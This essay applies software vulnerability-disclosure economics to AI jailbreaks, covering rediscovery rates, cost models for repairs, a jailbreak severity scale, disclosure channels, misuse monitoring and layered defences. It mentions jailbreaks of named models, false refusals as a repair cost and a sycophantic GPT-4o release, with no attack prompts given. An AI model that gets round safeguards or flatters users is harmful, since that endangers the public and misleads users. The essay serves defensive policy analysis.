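If the secret attacks cost as much as the public ones, the probability of rediscovery, p, has to be above 50% for reporting to be worthwhile. If they cost a tenth as much, p has to be above 91%. At the 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues measured, the secret attacks would have to cost almost seven times as much as the public ones. Rescorla assumed that attackers make every rediscovery, which makes reporting look better than it is.

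Rescorla thought p, the chance that someone else rediscovers a given flaw, was small because he assumed that people find flaws in random order. If a program has 10,000 flaws and people find 500 of them during its life, the chance of rediscovering any given flaw is at most 5%. He expected different researchers to look at different parts of a program, but acknowledged that if people always found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw that a researcher kept quiet about. He also found no clear sign that the supply of flaws was running out, so finding more of them might not be making software noticeably safer.

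### Ozment's reply

Ozment found a 7.7% rediscovery rate for Microsoft's flaws, which showed that different people find the same flaw more often than Rescorla had assumed. He also pointed out that Rescorla's database had unreliable dates, left out many flaws and did not account for how many people were searching.

Ozment assembled a cleaner history for one version of the OpenBSD operating system, and two of the models that fitted it suggested that the pool of flaws was shrinking. He warned that other models might fit without implying that it was. He and Stuart Schechter later studied a larger dataset and found that the decline started later and was slower than he had first estimated, but that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code were still becoming rarer.

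Even so, a rediscovery rate of 7.7% is far below the thresholds in Rescorla's inequality. The better reply is that the inequality depends on the chance that an attacker would ever find the flaw if nobody reported it, while Ozment's rate covers only the time before a fix. Ablon and Bogart found that secret exploits last 6.9 years on average, which implies a 52% chance that someone else finds and publishes the flaw within five years. That would be just enough to justify reporting if secret attacks do as much damage as public ones and attackers find flaws at about the same rate as the people who publish them.

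The costs are even less certain than p. Rescorla said there were no good data on secret exploitation, and cited observers who thought a flaw stayed secret for about a month on average. In the study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, attackers exploited 18 vulnerabilities for an average of 312 days before disclosure. A study of secretly exploited flaws will naturally include some long cases, but if such cases are common, C_priv is much larger than Rescorla supposed.

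### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Most of Rescorla's argument does not apply to an internal red team that works before release. Nobody outside is using the model yet, so a fix can't expose users who are slow to install it. C_pub is therefore close to zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery can justify the repair.

After release, a developer that hosts its own model can fix it for every user at once without publishing the jailbreak. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't make them install a fix, so the old argument applies more strongly than it did to Windows.

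Repairs to AI models have costs of their own, however. A repair can refuse harmless requests, and attackers may simply switch to another jailbreak or another model. A rough version of the inequality for AI would therefore be:

p × H × (1 − s) > F

Here p is the chance that attackers would find any of the jailbreaks the repair blocks, H is the harm they would do with them, s is the chance that they would do the same harm another way, and F is the total downside of the repair, including false refusals.

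Suppose a red team finds one of 50 related jailbreaks, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery by attackers. An attack would cause $1 million in harm, but half of the attackers would find another way to cause it if the jailbreaks were blocked. Blocking only the jailbreak the team found would save $10,000 on average. Blocking all 50 would save about $320,000, because attackers have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the repair also wrongly refuses 10,000 requests a day, at a cost of five cents each, it costs about $180,000 a year. That is worth paying if the repair blocks all 50 jailbreaks, but not if it blocks only one. If 90% of attackers would find another way, blocking all 50 would save about $64,000, which is less than the repair costs.

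A low rediscovery rate for individual jailbreaks is a poor reason not to repair them. The decision should depend on how often attackers would find any jailbreak in the same family, which a strict match rule does not measure.

There is little evidence on whether repairs block whole families of attacks or just move attackers to other techniques. Anthropic gives a success rate for its repair of the Amazon bypass, but it covers only the reported technique. 0DIN's unfinished test is more encouraging, since far fewer of its old jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on earlier models. Improvements to a whole system can evidently stop many known jailbreaks at once, though 0DIN expects some to survive each time.

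Attackers can also move to a different developer's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. An attacker who needs only what those two models can do loses little when Anthropic repairs Fable 5, though the repair matters more for help that only the strongest models can give.

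False refusals are easier to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. A developer could run similar tests before and after each repair to estimate F. False refusals also need not be permanent, as Anthropic showed when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August.

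### What high overlap implies

If independent searchers keep finding the same failures, a developer that knows about one should assume that others will soon know about it too. Keeping it quiet gives the developer little extra time, so fixing it quickly matters most.

If a failure has a 30% chance of being rediscovered each month, the chance that someone else finds it is 66% if it stays open for three months and about 8% if the developer repairs it in a week. If the monthly chance is 1%, those figures are 3% and 0.25%. Rushing the repair reduces the risk by 57 percentage points in the first case and by less than three in the second. In the second case, it may be better to spend the extra weeks on a repair that covers the whole family of related failures and refuses fewer harmless requests.

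The duplicate reports that Linux developers received in 2026 suggest that flaws found with widely available AI tools are closer to the 30% case. Nobody has published a comparable rate for jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American policy institute CNAS, says officials received reports that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken Fable 5. If they all found the same bypass independently within days, rediscovery was extremely fast. But CNAS doesn't say whether they found the same bypass, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one.

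High overlap between the internal team and outsiders also does not guarantee safety, because both groups may have found the easy failures and missed nearly all the hard ones.

### A severity scale that counts discoverability

Since a developer can't repair everything at once, it needs a way to decide what to repair first. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it also hopes developers and governments will use to discuss the risk from a given jailbreak. It has four axes:

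| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many different tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
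| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers can raise the provisional level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

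A jailbreak's severity level depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be level 0. Anyone who compares the severity of internal and outside findings should therefore score both as of the same date.

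Discoverability, the chance that others will find the same jailbreak, is part of the decision about how to respond. If two jailbreaks help an attacker equally, the one that others are more likely to find scores higher and should be fixed sooner. A jailbreak can also become more severe when somebody posts it online, even if the model has not changed.

The draft uses this axis to measure both how many people know the technique now, which is affected by the reporter's silence, and how many will work it out later, which is affected by its difficulty. An easy jailbreak found by one discreet person therefore seems to qualify for both the lowest and the highest score. If Amazon's researchers needed only ordinary requests, as Moussouris said, their discretion would have provided little protection.

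If two people who don't know each other submit the same jailbreak within a week of each other, it is easy to find, however trustworthy they both are. Anthropic could use submissions to its own bug bounty to check whether jailbreaks with low discoverability scores attract fewer duplicates.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, made a later proposal in November. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities.

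### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence most directly supports using more varied testers. Code readers and testers missed different faults in the railway experiment, and expert red teamers found universal jailbreaks that Anthropic's bounty participants had missed. When a lab chooses outside testers for its next round, it could favor those whose serious findings overlapped least with its own staff's in the last round.

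Bounties bring in more people. If they also paid for independent duplicates, the developer could measure how often different people find the same failure. This would tempt people to report one jailbreak under several names, so the payments would need to be small and the checks fairly strict.

Outsiders also need somewhere to send what they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, states that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI says that labs listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

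*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a way to pass a report to every developer it affects. The case for these remedies rests mostly on experience in software security, and nobody has measured well how many more AI failures researchers would report if they had legal protection. But developers give up very little by offering that protection, so it is worth trying even without strong evidence.

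Developers already share some reports with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks among the information members share. However, only member firms have access, so other developers whose models have the same weakness get no warning from it, and outside researchers can't use it to learn what others have already found.

Staged release gives a developer time to repair failures before many people can exploit them. In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, for example, outsiders found a universal jailbreak in a week, while the classifiers protected only a test system. A developer can also stage a release by restricting which customers have access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has approved, which reduces the number of possible attackers but also the number of outsiders who might report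 a failure. Tests with small early groups can also miss harms, as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o did.

Monitoring after release can catch failures that no tester thought of. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after replying. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is good evidence that monitoring helps, though the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also misses some harmful conversations.

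A 1% false-positive rate is also high when misuse is rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, the method will flag about 78 of them along with 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of flags will be correct. Claude therefore also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. This kind of monitoring works best against people who misuse the model repeatedly, because it can't retract an answer someone has already received.

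Developers usually combine several defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes using model training, isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring together. Two defences that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through only 1% if they failed independently. But suppose a tenth of attacks are strong and beat each defence 82% of the time, while the rest beat each one 2% of the time. Each defence still stops 90% overall, yet almost 7% of attacks get past both. This is the same result that Eckhardt and Lee obtained for separately written programs. A developer should therefore test its defences together, and prefer a new layer that fails on different attacks to one that only scores well on its own.

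### What a search that finds nothing shows

According to Anthropic, testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find nothing in T hours and each hour has the same independent chance of success, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. For 3,000 hours, the upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

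That limit is weak given how much effort follows a release. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it had 200 million users and one in 100,000 spent two hours attacking it, they would spend 4,000 hours in total. The public could find about four universal jailbreaks in that time without contradicting the testers' result.

A red team's failure to find a jailbreak can still be evidence that safeguards are strong. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, where attackers find a universal jailbreak once per 1,000 hours on average if they are weak and once per 100,000 hours if they are strong. If the red team finds none in 3,000 hours, the probability that the safeguards are weak falls from 50% to about 5%.

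This calculation assumes that the testers would have found what outsiders can find. If the testers lacked the right skills or tools, and so had only a 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in weak safeguards, the same clean result would lower the chance that the safeguards are weak only from 50% to 42%. The developer could use recall from earlier releases to judge which calculation is closer to the truth. Without it, adding more hours from the same testers can make the result look like stronger evidence than it is.

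A developer deciding whether to release a model can therefore infer that attackers with skills, access and tools similar to the red team's would probably need a lot of time to find a universal jailbreak. This doesn't rule one out, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. Before release, the developer should work out how it would notice such a jailbreak, how quickly it could fix it and when it would switch the model off.

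### The demand to block every jailbreak

According to Wired, the White House demanded in June 2026 that Anthropic block all jailbreaks. CNAS gives a narrower account, in which the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix a reported jailbreak and disable access to the model. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, cites media reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

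Anthropic replied that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but evidence from earlier releases supports the claim. In an Atlantic interview quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for defence, and said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Other critics objected more to the government's conduct than to the technical standard. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found the restrictions "baffling" given that the same administration was willing to loosen chip controls for China.

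If developers were required to block every jailbreak, nobody could verify that they had. Testers would need three million hours without a success, or about 1,500 people working for a year, just to show with 95% confidence that attackers would find fewer than one jailbreak per million hours. The result would apply only to the version they tested. A developer could come closer to meeting the requirement by refusing far more requests, but it would then withhold much of the help that defenders need.

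The government was right that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether a jailbreak matters. A rule based on severity and speed would be easier to check. As a precedent from software, Ozment describes a CERT/CC policy that gave makers 45 days to fix a reported flaw before it became public, with extensions for difficult cases. In one economic model he discusses, makers repair flaws too slowly without such a deadline. AI developers could have hours to fix a critical jailbreak and weeks to fix a minor one.

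Anthropic has accepted part of this idea. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks. Its fix for the Amazon bypass was ready 18 days after the government's order, but the model was switched off throughout, and Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry.
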